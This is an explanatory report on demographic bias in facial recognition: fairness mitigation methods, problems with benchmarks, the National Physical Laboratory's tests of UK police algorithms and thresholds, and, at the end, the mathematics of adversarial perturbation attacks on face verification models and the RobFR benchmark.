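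In *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (2026), group thresholds made false match rates (FMRs) on RFW more equal. They also raised the share of genuine pairs that an ArcFace model accepted from 61.2% to 63.2% at an FMR of 0.1%. This gain could be chance, because the results varied by more than five percentage points between parts of the test. It is also puzzling that the share rose in all eight subgroups, since a subgroup whose FMR was too high needs a stricter threshold, and a stricter threshold can't accept more genuine pairs. The more equal FMRs are therefore better established than the gain in accuracy.

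Group thresholds do not have to reduce overall accuracy, but they require a known or estimated group label for each person. Robinson and colleagues assumed that the ethnicity of the person in one of the two photos was known, and report similar results when software estimated it. An operator would still need a rule for people who fit none of the categories, or whose two photos get different labels.

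Score normalisation keeps one threshold for all groups and shifts the scores. It resembles the rescaling in some search algorithms but uses a separate set of faces (a cohort) instead of the gallery. *Score Normalization for Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition* (2024) applied several versions to five networks, and most made error rates more equal without lowering verification performance. These versions aligned the groups' impostor scores but made their genuine scores differ more.

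This can happen in a third invented group, C, which has group B's impostor scores and group A's genuine scores. At a threshold of 0.40, subtracting 0.15 from all of group C's scores lowers its FMR from 20% to zero but raises its FNMR from 10% to 40%. The network separates group C's genuine and impostor pairs less well, and neither a new threshold nor a shift in the scores can change that.

*Post-Comparison Mitigation of Demographic Bias in Face Recognition Using Fair Score Normalization* (2020) avoids group labels by clustering embeddings and computing a threshold for each cluster. *Balancing Biases and Preserving Privacy on Balanced Faces in the Wild* (2021) converts each embedding into a shorter one that keeps the person's identity but drops information about the subgroup, and reports more equal and slightly better results. Linghu and colleagues point out that methods of this kind often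 lower overall accuracy, because sex and ethnicity help tell people apart.

### Equal numbers in the training data

If networks do worse on some groups because the training data includes fewer people from those groups, training on equal numbers should help. Wang and colleagues tested this with 590,000 photos of 14,000 celebrities, 3,500 from each group. When ArcFace was trained on this set instead of CASIA-WebFace, its accuracy rose from 84.9% to 91.0% on African faces and from 92.2% to 93.9% on Caucasian ones. The gap between the best and worst groups shrank from 8.2 to 3.3 percentage points. The new set also had 40% more people than CASIA-WebFace, so balance may not explain all of the improvement.

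Wang and Deng's follow-up, *Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019), comes closer to isolating the effect of the racial mix. It used training sets of 12,000 people each and raised the Caucasian share from 40% to 70%, halving every other group's share. Accuracy on African faces fell only from 84.2% to 83.0%. With the 40% mix, accuracy was still 5.5 points lower on African faces than on Caucasian faces.

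The paper also introduced two large training sets that researchers still use. BUPT-Balancedface has 1.3 million photos, with 7,000 people per group, and BUPT-Globalface has 2 million, in roughly the proportions of the world's population. ArcFace's average accuracy on RFW was 94.6% after training on Balancedface and 95.4% after training on Globalface. Accuracy on African faces was almost the same, at 94.0% with Balancedface and 93.9% with Globalface. Balancedface gave more even results mainly because accuracy was lower for the other three groups. Part of that difference is probably due to Balancedface having fewer photos.

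In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) drew 89 training sets from BUPT-Balancedface, each with 5,000 people and 18 photos per person, and varied only the racial mix. The table shows the accuracy of ArcFace on RFW after training on some of these sets, with the variance in accuracy between the four groups as the measure of bias.

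| Training mix | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% each | 71.7 | 71.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 13.5 |
| 30% African, 23.3% each of the others | 73.0 | 71.8 | 79.3 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 8.2 |
| African only | 78.9 | 71.1 | 77.3 | 76.7 | 76.0 | 8.8 |
| Half African, half Caucasian | 76.4 | 72.9 | 83.7 | 77.1 | 77.5 | 15.2 |
| 25% African, 75% Asian | 71.5 | 70.2 | 72.1 | 70.4 | 71.0 | 0.6 |

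Training only on African faces gave higher mean accuracy and lower variance across groups than the balanced mix. The mix with the most even results was a poor choice because it achieved equality by making the network nearly nine points worse on Caucasian faces and no better on any other group.

The smaller differences in variance are unreliable. In one case, replacing about 83 of the 5,000 people changed the variance from 12.2 to 8.2, and that change of 4 points is most of the difference between the first two rows. The networks were also weak, with accuracies around 75%, so the best mix for a strong network might be different.

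The experiment still shows that photos of different groups are not equally useful for training. A network trained only on African faces was more accurate on Asian faces (71%) than one trained only on Asian faces (66%). The way Wang and Deng assembled their sets may be part of the reason. MS-Celeb-1M had only about 2,000 Indians and 5,000 Asians, so they downloaded the rest through Google. Gwilliam and colleagues found that Asian and Indian faces fill more of the picture than African and Caucasian faces in the training photos, while in RFW faces from all four groups fill a similar share. They doubt that this explains everything, because an even split between African and Caucasian faces should then have been the fairest mix, but another mix was fairer.

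### Changing how the network trains

ArcFace's training margin, which pulls each person's photos together, is normally the same for everyone, but Wang and Deng varied it by group. They kept the Caucasian margin at 0.3 radians and used reinforcement learning to choose values between 0.3 and 0.6 for the other groups, according to how far each lagged behind. With BUPT-Globalface, this raised accuracy on RFW from 95.4% to 95.8% on average and from 93.9% to 94.9% for African faces, but lowered it from 97.4% to 97.1% for Caucasian faces.

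The simpler rule of giving larger margins to groups with fewer photos failed for Asian faces, which were numerous in the training set but still the hardest to recognise. Wang, Zhang and Deng (2022) instead learned the margins from a small balanced set of extra photos in *Meta Balanced Network for Fair Face Recognition*. Average accuracy rose to 95.9%, but accuracy on Caucasian faces fell to 96.9%.

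These methods need group labels only during training, so the finished system doesn't have to classify anyone by ethnicity. But all the figures are accuracies measured at the best threshold for each group.

In August 2026, Linghu and colleagues published a method aimed at false matches under a shared threshold. They keep ArcFace's loss and add a contrastive one that compares photos directly. For a photo a, with P the other photos of the same person and N a selection of photos of strangers, the added penalty is:

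L(a) = −(1/|P|) Σ_{p in P} log [ e^(s·cos(a,p)) / Σ_{x in P or N} e^(s·cos(a,x)) ]

Because s is 64, the most similar strangers dominate the sum. A stranger with a cosine of 0.4 counts about 600 times (e^6.4) as much as one with a cosine of 0.3. The version that most reliably reduced bias includes in N only the ten most similar strangers from the same demographic group, who are the most likely to cause false matches in use.

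Linghu and colleagues also retrained or reapplied older methods under the same conditions. The table shows results on RFW for their 50-layer network after training on BUPT-Balancedface. The last two columns are Gini coefficients.

| Method | Group labels needed | Genuine pairs accepted | Inequality in FMR | Inequality in FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace alone | never | 74.1% | 0.637 | 0.135 |
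| Group-specific margins (RamFace) | in training | 73.1% | 0.819 | 0.115 |
| Score normalisation by group | in use | 75.3% | 0.576 | 0.108 |
| Score normalisation by cluster | never | 74.2% | 0.637 | 0.138 |
| MixFairFace | never | 77.2% | 0.758 | 0.086 |
| Contrastive, ten hardest strangers | in training | 74.7% | 0.577 | 0.119 |

On this network, normalisation by group did as well as the new training method without any retraining, but it requires knowing each person's group when the system is in use. MixFairFace, which mixes the features of different people during training, has the drawback of lower accuracy on IJB-C, a larger and more varied test. It accepted 73.4% of genuine pairs there, compared with 90.9% for plain ArcFace.

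The FMR column deserves little weight. Every value in it is within 0.001 of an odd multiple of 1/33, and those are the values the coefficient can take when eleven false matches are divided among four groups of equal size. If the values arose this way, the improvement from 0.637 to 0.577 could come from a single false match moving from one group to another, for example if the counts changed from 7, 2, 2 and 0 to 6, 3, 2 and 0.

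Better evidence for the contrastive method is that it lowered inequality in FMR in all six combinations of three test sets and two networks, while accepting slightly more genuine pairs each time. The largest reduction was from 0.64 to 0.34, on BFW with the larger network, and the smallest was from 0.79 to 0.77, on VGGFace2 with the smaller one. The method's main drawback is the labelling it requires, because the largest training collections have no reliable record of ethnicity.

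In the same study, Linghu and colleagues also trained plain ArcFace on the unbalanced BUPT-Globalface. Compared with training on balanced data, inequality in FMR on BFW nearly doubled, from 0.44 to 0.82, but inequality in FNMR fell on both test sets and halved on RFW. Balanced training data therefore reduced inequality in FMR on BFW but not inequality in FNMR, although the two training sets also differ in size.

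### What a test should balance

Equal numbers matter even less in a test set. Wu and Bowyer (2023), in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, compared score distributions for 200, 100 and 50 people per group and found no significant difference. An error rate is a share, so testing more people makes it more precise without moving it up or down. (In one-to-many search, the number of people in the gallery does matter.)

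Wang and colleagues found that covering parts of the face, darkening the picture or adding noise widened the accuracy gap between the Caucasian and African groups in RFW. A test that has worse photos of one group will therefore exaggerate that group's disadvantage. In BFW, average brightness ranges from below 10 to above 220 on a scale of 0 to 255, and nobody controlled the angle of the head.

Wu and Bowyer built an alternative test set from VGGFace2, the collection BFW comes from. They kept sharp, nearly frontal, moderately bright photos and removed those that seemed to show the wrong person. They then applied a threshold set from white men's scores to everyone. The false match rate for Asian women was 53 times that for white men on BFW, 27 times on a random sample of VGGFace2, and 16 times on the cleaned set. Photo selection can therefore change the measured gap more than threefold, but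 a large gap remains after cleaning.

On a harder selection from the cleaned set, five networks' acceptance rates for genuine pairs were on average 15 percentage points lower for Asian women than for white men. The most accurate network accepted 90.0% of genuine pairs for Asian women and between 95.8% and 98.8% for each of the other seven groups, so Asian women accounted for more than a third of the genuine pairs it rejected. Hair may contribute to the gap between women's and men's genuine scores, which narrowed by about a quarter on average when Wu and Bowyer matched the visible area of the face. That reduction was far smaller than in the mugshot experiments.

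### Labels, celebrities and small numbers

RFW's four categories describe human variation only crudely. Its Asian and Indian groups are defined by nationality and the other two by the output of a commercial program, Face++, so the African group can include anyone the program classified as African. In their 2022 paper, Wang and colleagues call race labels unstable and rename the four groups as skin tones I to IV, from lightest to darkest, but they report the same accuracies as in 2018. Skin tone doesn't explain those accuracies well, because all four academic models did worse on the Asian group, the second lightest, than on the darker Indian group. A Brazilian benchmark, *UFPR-PEs* (2026), uses people's self-declared race or colour, which at least avoids guessing.

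Celebrities are an unusual sample, with many professional photos, and they also appear in training data. Wang and colleagues removed RFW's overlap with two training sets, but training a network on MS-Celeb-1M itself would expose it to the people in the test.

Choosing hard pairs makes labelling errors more harmful. If a collection lists one person under two names, the resulting "impostor" pair will look very similar, and a wrong photo in someone's folder creates a very dissimilar "genuine" pair. A search for hard pairs selects these errors. Wang and colleagues cleaned the photos by hand, but Linghu and colleagues still found a few people listed under more than one ethnicity and corrected the errors. In VGGFace2, Wu and Bowyer found enough wrong photos to produce a visible cluster of supposedly genuine pairs with scores typical of strangers.

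Accuracy on RFW has also become too high to separate good methods from bad ones. The ten methods that Linghu and colleagues tested on the smaller network had average accuracies between 95.1% and 95.5%, but the share of genuine pairs they accepted at a fixed FMR ranged from 72% to 77%. Researchers still use the test, and *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) applied it to general-purpose AI models that accept images.

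With 3,000 impostor pairs per group, the smallest nonzero FMR the standard RFW test can measure is 1 in 3,000. *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026) had to substitute half that rate for any group without a false match, because a zero would have made its ratios meaningless. NIST compares groups at an overall FMR of about 1 in 33,000. At that rate, a group in the standard RFW test would usually have no false matches. The full set of 50 million impostor pairs could measure such rates, but most papers report only the accuracies.

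## The tests of British police face search

British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a shop camera or a phone, with custody photographs, which officers take of people after arrest. Software lists the most similar faces in the Police National Database. Operators check the list and pass any matches to investigating officers, according to POST, the UK Parliament's research office. The database holds more than 19 million custody photographs, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

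The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, has tested the algorithm behind these searches and three others for police use. It ran all four on the same 400 or so volunteers, so their results are easier to compare than those of separate tests. The volunteers stated their own sex and ethnicity, whereas the academic benchmarks used guessed labels. But NIST's tests include millions of people, and the much smaller sample here limits what the results can show about any one demographic group.

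### One algorithm at five thresholds

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the database's current algorithm, from the company Cognitec. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, published the results in December 2025. Most of the 401 volunteers came from agencies that supply actors and extras, and those under 18 were police cadets. The volunteers included 60 Black women, 51 Black men, 53 Asian women, 45 Asian men, 82 white women and 86 white men. "Asian" here mainly means people of Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi background.

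In 2022, staff photographed each volunteer several times, both in the style of a custody photograph and with a smartphone and an ordinary camera. The volunteers also took selfies. The gallery held about 180,000 real custody photographs of some 116,000 people, with about 30,000 photographs for each combination of sex and ethnic group. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's own photograph in the gallery and 3,914 without it.

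With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, or 99.91%. In two of the other three, the right person came second, and in the third the software could not process the picture. The 99.91% excludes searches for people who are not in the gallery, which always return wrong faces when there is no threshold.

The table shows the results when the software returns only faces that reach a threshold. The second column gives the TPIR, and the others give the FPIR.

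| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

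At a setting of 0.90, the software produced no false positives and found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white ones and 87% of Black ones. It did worst on Black men, at 83%. Lowering the setting to 0.80 raised the share found to about 99% in every ethnic group, but it also produced false positives, which affected Black women most.

Wilding and Boffey reported that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women "at certain settings". That ratio applies at a setting of 0.80. It falls to 12 at 0.75 and 5 at 0.70, although the difference in percentage points is much larger at these lower settings.

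### What 60 women can establish

The laboratory searched for each volunteer about ten times without their photograph in the gallery, so the 9.9% figure comes from nearly 600 searches for Black women. These searches are not independent, because a woman who resembles someone in the gallery in one photograph probably does in her others. In an earlier test of another algorithm, one volunteer scored highly against five people in the gallery, and the laboratory could not find out why.

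The laboratory's standard errors, which estimate how far a measured rate typically is from the true rate, account for this. For Black women the standard error is 2.6 percentage points, the same as about 130 searches would have given if each had been for a different woman. The true rate for women like these could plausibly be between 5% and 15%.

The estimate for Black women is precise enough to show that their false positive rate differs from that of Black men, which was 0.4% with a standard error of 0.3 points. If the two groups had the same true rate, a gap this large would appear by chance less than once in a thousand tests (p < 0.001). The data are not enough to determine whether Black women also have a higher true rate than Asian men, whose measured rate was 5.3% with a standard error of 2.2 points.

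The ratio of almost 100 is much less certain. Among white volunteers, the average rate and its standard error are both 0.04%, which happens when one person accounts for all of a group's false positives. The figures fit one false positive for one white woman. A second would have halved the ratio, and none would have made it infinite. The test supports the claim that Black women had far more false positives than white women, but not any particular multiple.

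Some of the other differences rest on weaker evidence. The p-value is 0.033 for the gap between white and Black volunteers in correct matches at 0.90, and 0.025 for the gap between women and men in false positives at 0.80. When there is no real difference, about one in twenty such comparisons will give a p-value below 0.05 by chance. The laboratory made more than a dozen comparisons and decided not to correct for this.

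Testing more algorithms on the same women adds little evidence about Black women in general, because the same few faces may cause errors each time. NIST's similar finding for many search algorithms is stronger evidence because it comes from a different and much larger group of people.

The volunteers' photographs were also much better than many police pictures. The faces were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and staff generally retook blurred photographs. They collected each person's pictures within a day or two, so the test does not measure the effect of aging. A search comparing a poor camera image with a ten-year-old custody photograph would probably miss more people, and the test cannot show whether it would miss more from some groups than others.

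### Who appears on the list

A false positive in this kind of search mainly affects someone in the database. If the police search for a burglar they have never arrested, the software may return the custody photograph of an innocent person, who then becomes a possible suspect. The National Physical Laboratory therefore also counted how many of the wrongly returned people came from each demographic group.

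With no threshold and equal numbers of searches for each group, the wrong faces at the top of the list were fairly evenly divided, from 13% white men to 20% Black women. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of them and white men 4%. However, only about a third of the searches returned anyone at that threshold, so every group had fewer false positives than with no threshold.

The police do not search for equal numbers of people from each group. When the laboratory weighted the searches to match arrests in England and Wales, the share of Black women among the wrong faces fell from 37% to 9%. It concluded that the mix of people searched for can matter more than bias in the algorithm. That is true of each group's share of the wrong faces, but Black women made up only 1% of the arrests, so their share of the wrong faces was still about nine times their share of the searches. Asian men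 made up 7% of the arrests and 27% of the wrong faces, while white men made up 69% of the arrests and 29% of the wrong faces.

These calculations still use the balanced gallery of 180,000 photographs. The real database is about 100 times as large and presumably contains mostly white men. If it has 18 million photographs in the same proportions as the arrests, it holds about six times as many photographs of Black women as the test gallery. If false positives also occur only within a group, then by the formula for gallery size, Black women's FPIR at 0.80 would rise from 9.9% to nearly 50%. This estimate is probably too high, because some women account for a disproportionate share of the false positives.

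The larger database would hold more than 400 times as many photographs of white men as the test gallery. The test found no false positives for them at 0.80, but it could easily have missed a true rate of 1 in 10,000, which would grow to about 4% in the larger database. A balanced gallery is a good way to compare the algorithm's performance across groups, but the false positive rates in an actual police search could be very different.

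### Three other algorithms on the same volunteers

*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes the National Physical Laboratory's first test, which examined the NEC algorithm that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police used. The laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) covers the planned replacement for Cognitec. The table compares the NEC, Cognitec and Idemia algorithms on searches with still photographs. The last column shows how many people each would miss at a threshold high enough to prevent every false positive in the test.

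| Algorithm | Right person first, no threshold | Missed with no false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitec | 99.91% | 8.1% at 0.90 |
| NEC | 100% | about 0.3% |
| Idemia | 100% | 0% |

The Cognitec figure is an upper limit, because the lowest threshold without false positives lies between 0.85 and 0.90. Even so, the other two separated genuine matches from false ones much better, a difference that barely shows in the figures for searches without a threshold.

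Idemia's software made no errors at thresholds from 3052 to 3981 on its own scale, because every genuine match scored at least 3981 and no stranger scored above 3051. Outside this range, accuracy differed between groups. At a threshold of 2010, where 5% of searches for people not in the database gave a false positive, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women. At 7727, the software found 98.3% of Asian men but 90.2% of Black women.

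The police can avoid both problems by choosing a threshold inside the range, if that range stays free of errors in practice. Poor photographs are probably a greater concern than the larger database. In the test, Idemia's FPIR fell roughly tenfold for every 480 points added to the threshold. If that trend continues, a threshold of 3500 would give false positives in about 0.4% of searches of a gallery 100 times as large. Poor photographs, however, lower genuine scores. The results at 7727 suggest that the software would start to miss Black women first if blur lowered everyone's scores by a similar amount.

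The laboratory also tested live face recognition, in which software compares passers-by on camera with a watchlist of wanted people. The volunteers walked past police cameras about ten times each during five real deployments in London and Cardiff, among crowds of 7,000 to 38,000 people. Staff later compared the saved video with the custody photographs. At a threshold of 0.60, NEC's software found the right person 89% of the time.

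On the most crowded day, NEC found 77% of volunteers shorter than 170 cm, compared with 91% of taller ones, probably because other people blocked the camera's view. Most of the police cadets came that day, so occlusion may explain part of the lower success rate for people under 21. If the results had been reported only by age, readers could have mistaken the effect of crowding for a weakness in recognising young faces.

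The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used the same video. At a threshold of 55, Corsight also found 89% of people. It raised 7 false alerts in about 4,000 walks past the cameras, compared with 12 for NEC, a difference that could be due to chance. The laboratory's headline figures, 1 false alert in 5,700 for Corsight and 1 in 6,000 for NEC, look almost equal only because the laboratory assumed a watchlist of 18,000 photographs for Corsight and 10,000 for NEC.

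| Corsight threshold | Right person found | False alerts | People who triggered them | Estimated rate for Black women, 18,000 photos | Equitable with 18,000? | With 1,800? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 83% | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 55 | 89% | 7 | 3 | 1 in 1,200 | yes | yes |
| 50 | 92% | 21 | 10 | 1 in 375 | no | yes |

The laboratory measured false alert rates against 180,000 photographs and divided them by 10 or 100 to estimate the rates for shorter watchlists. Some police forces have used the threshold of 55. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, reports in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) that Essex Police stopped using live face recognition after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias, but it does not name the algorithm.

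### When the laboratory calls a system equitable

In its tests of NEC, Cognitec and Idemia, the laboratory accepted a system as equitable if it met any one of three conditions:

- the groups do not differ at all, for example because there are no false positives
- they differ, but not by a statistically significant amount
- the difference has no real consequences for the people concerned

The first condition makes sense if the system makes no errors, but a test can only show that none occurred during the test. With no false positives in about 600 searches for Black women, the true rate could still be 0.5%, or higher because the searches are not independent. The third condition is also reasonable, though vague. For Corsight, the laboratory made it more specific by treating a significant difference as a concern if any group's false alert rate exceeded 1 in 1,000, a benchmark from police guidance.

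The second condition is a mistake in reasoning, because a difference that the test could not distinguish from chance, and so is not significant, can still be large. The fewer people a laboratory tests, the more likely a biased system is to pass. NEC's live system found Black women 83% of the time and everyone else 90%, with a p-value of 0.051. Mansfield classed the system as equitable across sex and ethnicity because this was just above 0.05. Testing a couple more Black women with similar results would probably have changed that classification.

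Corsight's pass at a threshold of 55 is even less informative. Judging by the rates, one Black woman triggered five of the seven false alerts, and an Asian man and a Black man triggered one each. At a threshold of 50, there were 21 false alerts and the differences between groups were significant. Raising the threshold to 55 removed two thirds of the false alerts, and so most of the evidence about differences between groups. The estimated rate for Black women, 1 in 1,200, is only just within the benchmark and depends entirely on one person.

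An equivalence test would avoid this problem. The tester decides beforehand how large a gap is acceptable, say five percentage points, and passes the system only if the data rule out a larger one. NEC's gap of seven points has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 14 points, so the system would not pass. This would show that the test was too small to establish that the system treats Black women equally, but it would not prove that the system treats them worse.

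The verdict also depends on what the laboratory measures. In 2023 it judged NEC's searches with still photographs only by how often they found the right person, because the police used no threshold for them. The rate was 100% for every group, so the laboratory called the searches equitable. Cognitec's 99.91% would have passed by that standard too. Cognitec's problem appeared only when the laboratory also searched for people who were not in the gallery. The laboratory published no overall verdict on Cognitec.

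The laboratory did publish the rates and standard errors for each group, so readers can apply a stricter rule. It also used a much longer watchlist than the police do, which produces more errors and makes differences easier to detect. Mansfield recommended a threshold of at least 0.60 for NEC because, below that, false alerts fell disproportionately on Black people. Black volunteers made 29% of the walks but were 22 of the 33 volunteers who triggered false alerts at 0.56.

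### The threshold that the police raised and lowered again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in Cognitec's algorithm in September 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published the results. Wilding and Boffey, using documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, report that the council then ordered a higher threshold. This greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the next month.

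When the higher threshold cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%, the police lost three quarters of their possible matches, but the percentages don't reveal how many of the lost matches were correct. Of 1,000 searches, 560 would have returned a possible match before the change and 140 after it. If 150 of the original 560 matches were correct, and all 140 that remained were among them, the police lost 10 correct leads and avoided 410 wrong ones. If 500 were correct, and the remaining 140 were again all correct, they lost 360 correct leads and avoided only 60 wrong ones. The council could have measured the loss by counting how many leads officers later confirmed at each threshold.

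The size of the fall is surprising, because in the laboratory's tests the software found 92% of the volunteers who were in the gallery even at 0.90. Unless the police went well above 0.90, either most of the lost matches were wrong or real police photographs score much lower than the volunteers' did. If most of the lost matches were wrong, the forces gave up little of value. If police photographs score much lower, the forces' complaint was justified, but the laboratory's figures are a poor guide to how well the searches work.

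The Home Office said that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". Those circumstances depend on the threshold, and neither the Home Office nor the council would tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. At 0.90, the bias in false positives would be close to zero on photographs like those in the test, while at 0.75, nearly four in ten searches for a Black woman who is not in the database would return someone else.

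The police could also show operators fewer innocent people by shortening the list. Mansfield suggested showing about 10 faces instead of 200, because NEC's software always ranked the right person first. Cognitec's software did so almost as reliably with good photographs. However, a shorter list would not reduce the differences between demographic groups, and it might leave out the right person when the photographs are poor.

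Officials outside the police learned of the problem later. According to a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, ministers knew from October 2024. The data protection regulator, the ICO, heard only in late November 2025, and called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives for women.

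### Whether human review prevents the harm

The Home Office's main reply was that trained officers review every result before anyone acts on it. In *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, it expressed confidence that training and established procedures protect the public. The laboratory did not test human review, so its results neither support nor contradict this. By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database. The APCC, which represents police and crime commissioners, also knew of no case of harm but attributed this more to luck than to design. Nobody knows how many people the police have questioned because of a false match.

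The Home Office also said that the new Idemia algorithm, which it expected to introduce in 2026, had "no statistically significant bias". That is accurate at thresholds where the algorithm made no errors, but at a threshold of 7727 the laboratory found statistically significant differences by sex and ethnicity.

Experience in the United States shows that human involvement is not enough by itself. Police officers made the wrongful arrests that the Federation of American Scientists has counted, and store employees received Rite Aid's false alerts. In Britain, Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, is suing the Metropolitan Police after live face recognition wrongly identified him. He says officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, considers the technology too dangerous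 for police even if it is fully accurate.

The government asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces search the database and whether the bias had affected anyone. Its November 2026 report casts doubt on the claim that review reliably catches mistakes. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes the inspectors' finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence" (RFR means searches made after an event). Some investigators did not look for enough other evidence before acting on a possible match. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on the software and took inappropriate action.

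The inspectors also found that users had uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, which the laboratory's tests did not cover. Forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, so people who should no longer have been in the database could still appear as false matches. A week before the inspectors reported, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new laws on police face recognition and an independent watchdog.

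## Small pixel changes and the benchmarks that measure them

An attacker computes an adversarial perturbation to cause an error, whereas nobody was trying to cause the errors in the police tests. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra, 2020) traces the idea to 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that adding a tiny amount of noise to an image could make an image-recognition network give the wrong answer. Their method searched for the smallest change that caused an error. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published a faster method that needs only one step. Researchers have since adapted both ideas to face recognition.

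### Why tiny changes add up

Let f(x) be the embedding of a photo x, scaled to length 1, and let t be the threshold. The cosine similarity between x and a reference photo r is then s(x, r) = f(x) · f(r). A perturbation δ is a list of changes, one for each colour value in the photo, and the budget ε limits its size ‖δ‖.

- Dodging, for a genuine pair that matches: find a δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε so that s(x + δ, r) < t.
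- Impersonation, for an impostor pair that does not match: find a δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε so that s(x + δ, r) ≥ t.

Researchers usually measure the size of δ in one of two ways:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²)

The size of an adversarial perturbation can be measured as the largest change to any single pixel value or as the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images. An ordinary image file stores each value as a whole number, or level, from 0 to 255. A limit of 8 levels on the largest change allows every value to change by up to 8. A limit on the Euclidean distance allows a few values to change a lot if the rest hardly change.

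For small changes, the score behaves roughly like a weighted sum:

s(x + δ, r) ≈ s(x, r) + Σ wᵢ δᵢ

Each weight wᵢ in the gradient gives the effect of one colour value on the score. To raise the score as much as possible, an attacker moves every value by the full budget ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score then rises by ε Σ |wᵢ|.

A colour image of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 values. Suppose the weights on these values are all the same size and form a direction of length 1, so that each has size 1/√37,632, or about 0.0052. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 8 levels is 8/255, or about 0.031. If every value changes by that amount, up or down to match the sign of its weight, the image shifts along that direction by √37,632 × 8/255, or about 6. Random noise of the same size typically shifts the image by only about 0.031, because the increases and decreases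 mostly cancel out. A grainy photo can therefore match normally while an equally small computed change makes the match fail.

The shift of 6 is a distance in the image, not a change in the cosine, which can't exceed 1. If the gradient had a length of 0.05, the score would change by about 0.3, enough to lower a genuine pair from 0.65 to 0.35. The shift is largest when all the values have equal weight. If only a quarter of them had any weight, it would halve to about 3.

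### How testers search for the change

The gradient-sign method of 2014 computes the weights once and moves every value by the full budget. In a real network the weights change with the image, so iterative methods take many small steps, recompute the weights after each one, and trim the result to fit the budget. The Carlini-Wagner method looks for the smallest change that flips the decision.

Testers use these methods to measure how fragile a model is. A search can fail even when a harmful change exists, so a tester who searches badly will make a model look safer than it is.

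The methods need the gradient, so they require full knowledge of the model, which is called white-box access. In a black-box test, the tester lacks this access but can compute the change on a different model. This often works because models partly rely on the same features. Suppose that the weights of two models all have the same size as in the example above but agree in sign for only 55% of the values. A change computed on the first model then shifts the second by about 0.6, which is a tenth of the full effect but still about 20 times the typical effect of random noise.

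### RobFR: how little it takes

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested 15 ordinary face recognition models, nine models with defences and two commercial services in *RobFR*, a benchmark they later revised. The ordinary models had 1.2 million to 44 million parameters and covered several families of architecture and training loss. The main results use the 6,000 pairs in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), with genuine pairs for dodging and impostor pairs for impersonation. The researchers reached similar conclusions with frames from YouTube videos, pairs that compare a frontal photo with a profile, and 6,000 pairs from the larger MegaFace collection.

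The white-box tests searched for the smallest change that flipped the decision on each pair. With an iterative method, the largest change to any colour value in a dodging attack had a median of 1.1 to 1.8 levels out of 255, depending on the model. For impersonation, the median was 0.8 to 1.4 levels. Image files store whole levels, so in practice an attacker would need changes of one or two levels.

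The table shows the results of the Carlini–Wagner method, the strongest in the benchmark, for nine of the models. The last two columns give the root-mean-square change in levels, which is the Euclidean distance divided by the square root of the number of values. The thresholds are converted to cosines.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy on LFW | Threshold | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
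| FaceNet | 27.9 | 99.2% | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| SphereFace | 28.1 | 98.2% | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| ArcFace | 43.8 | 99.5% | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| MobileFace | 1.2 | 99.5% | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
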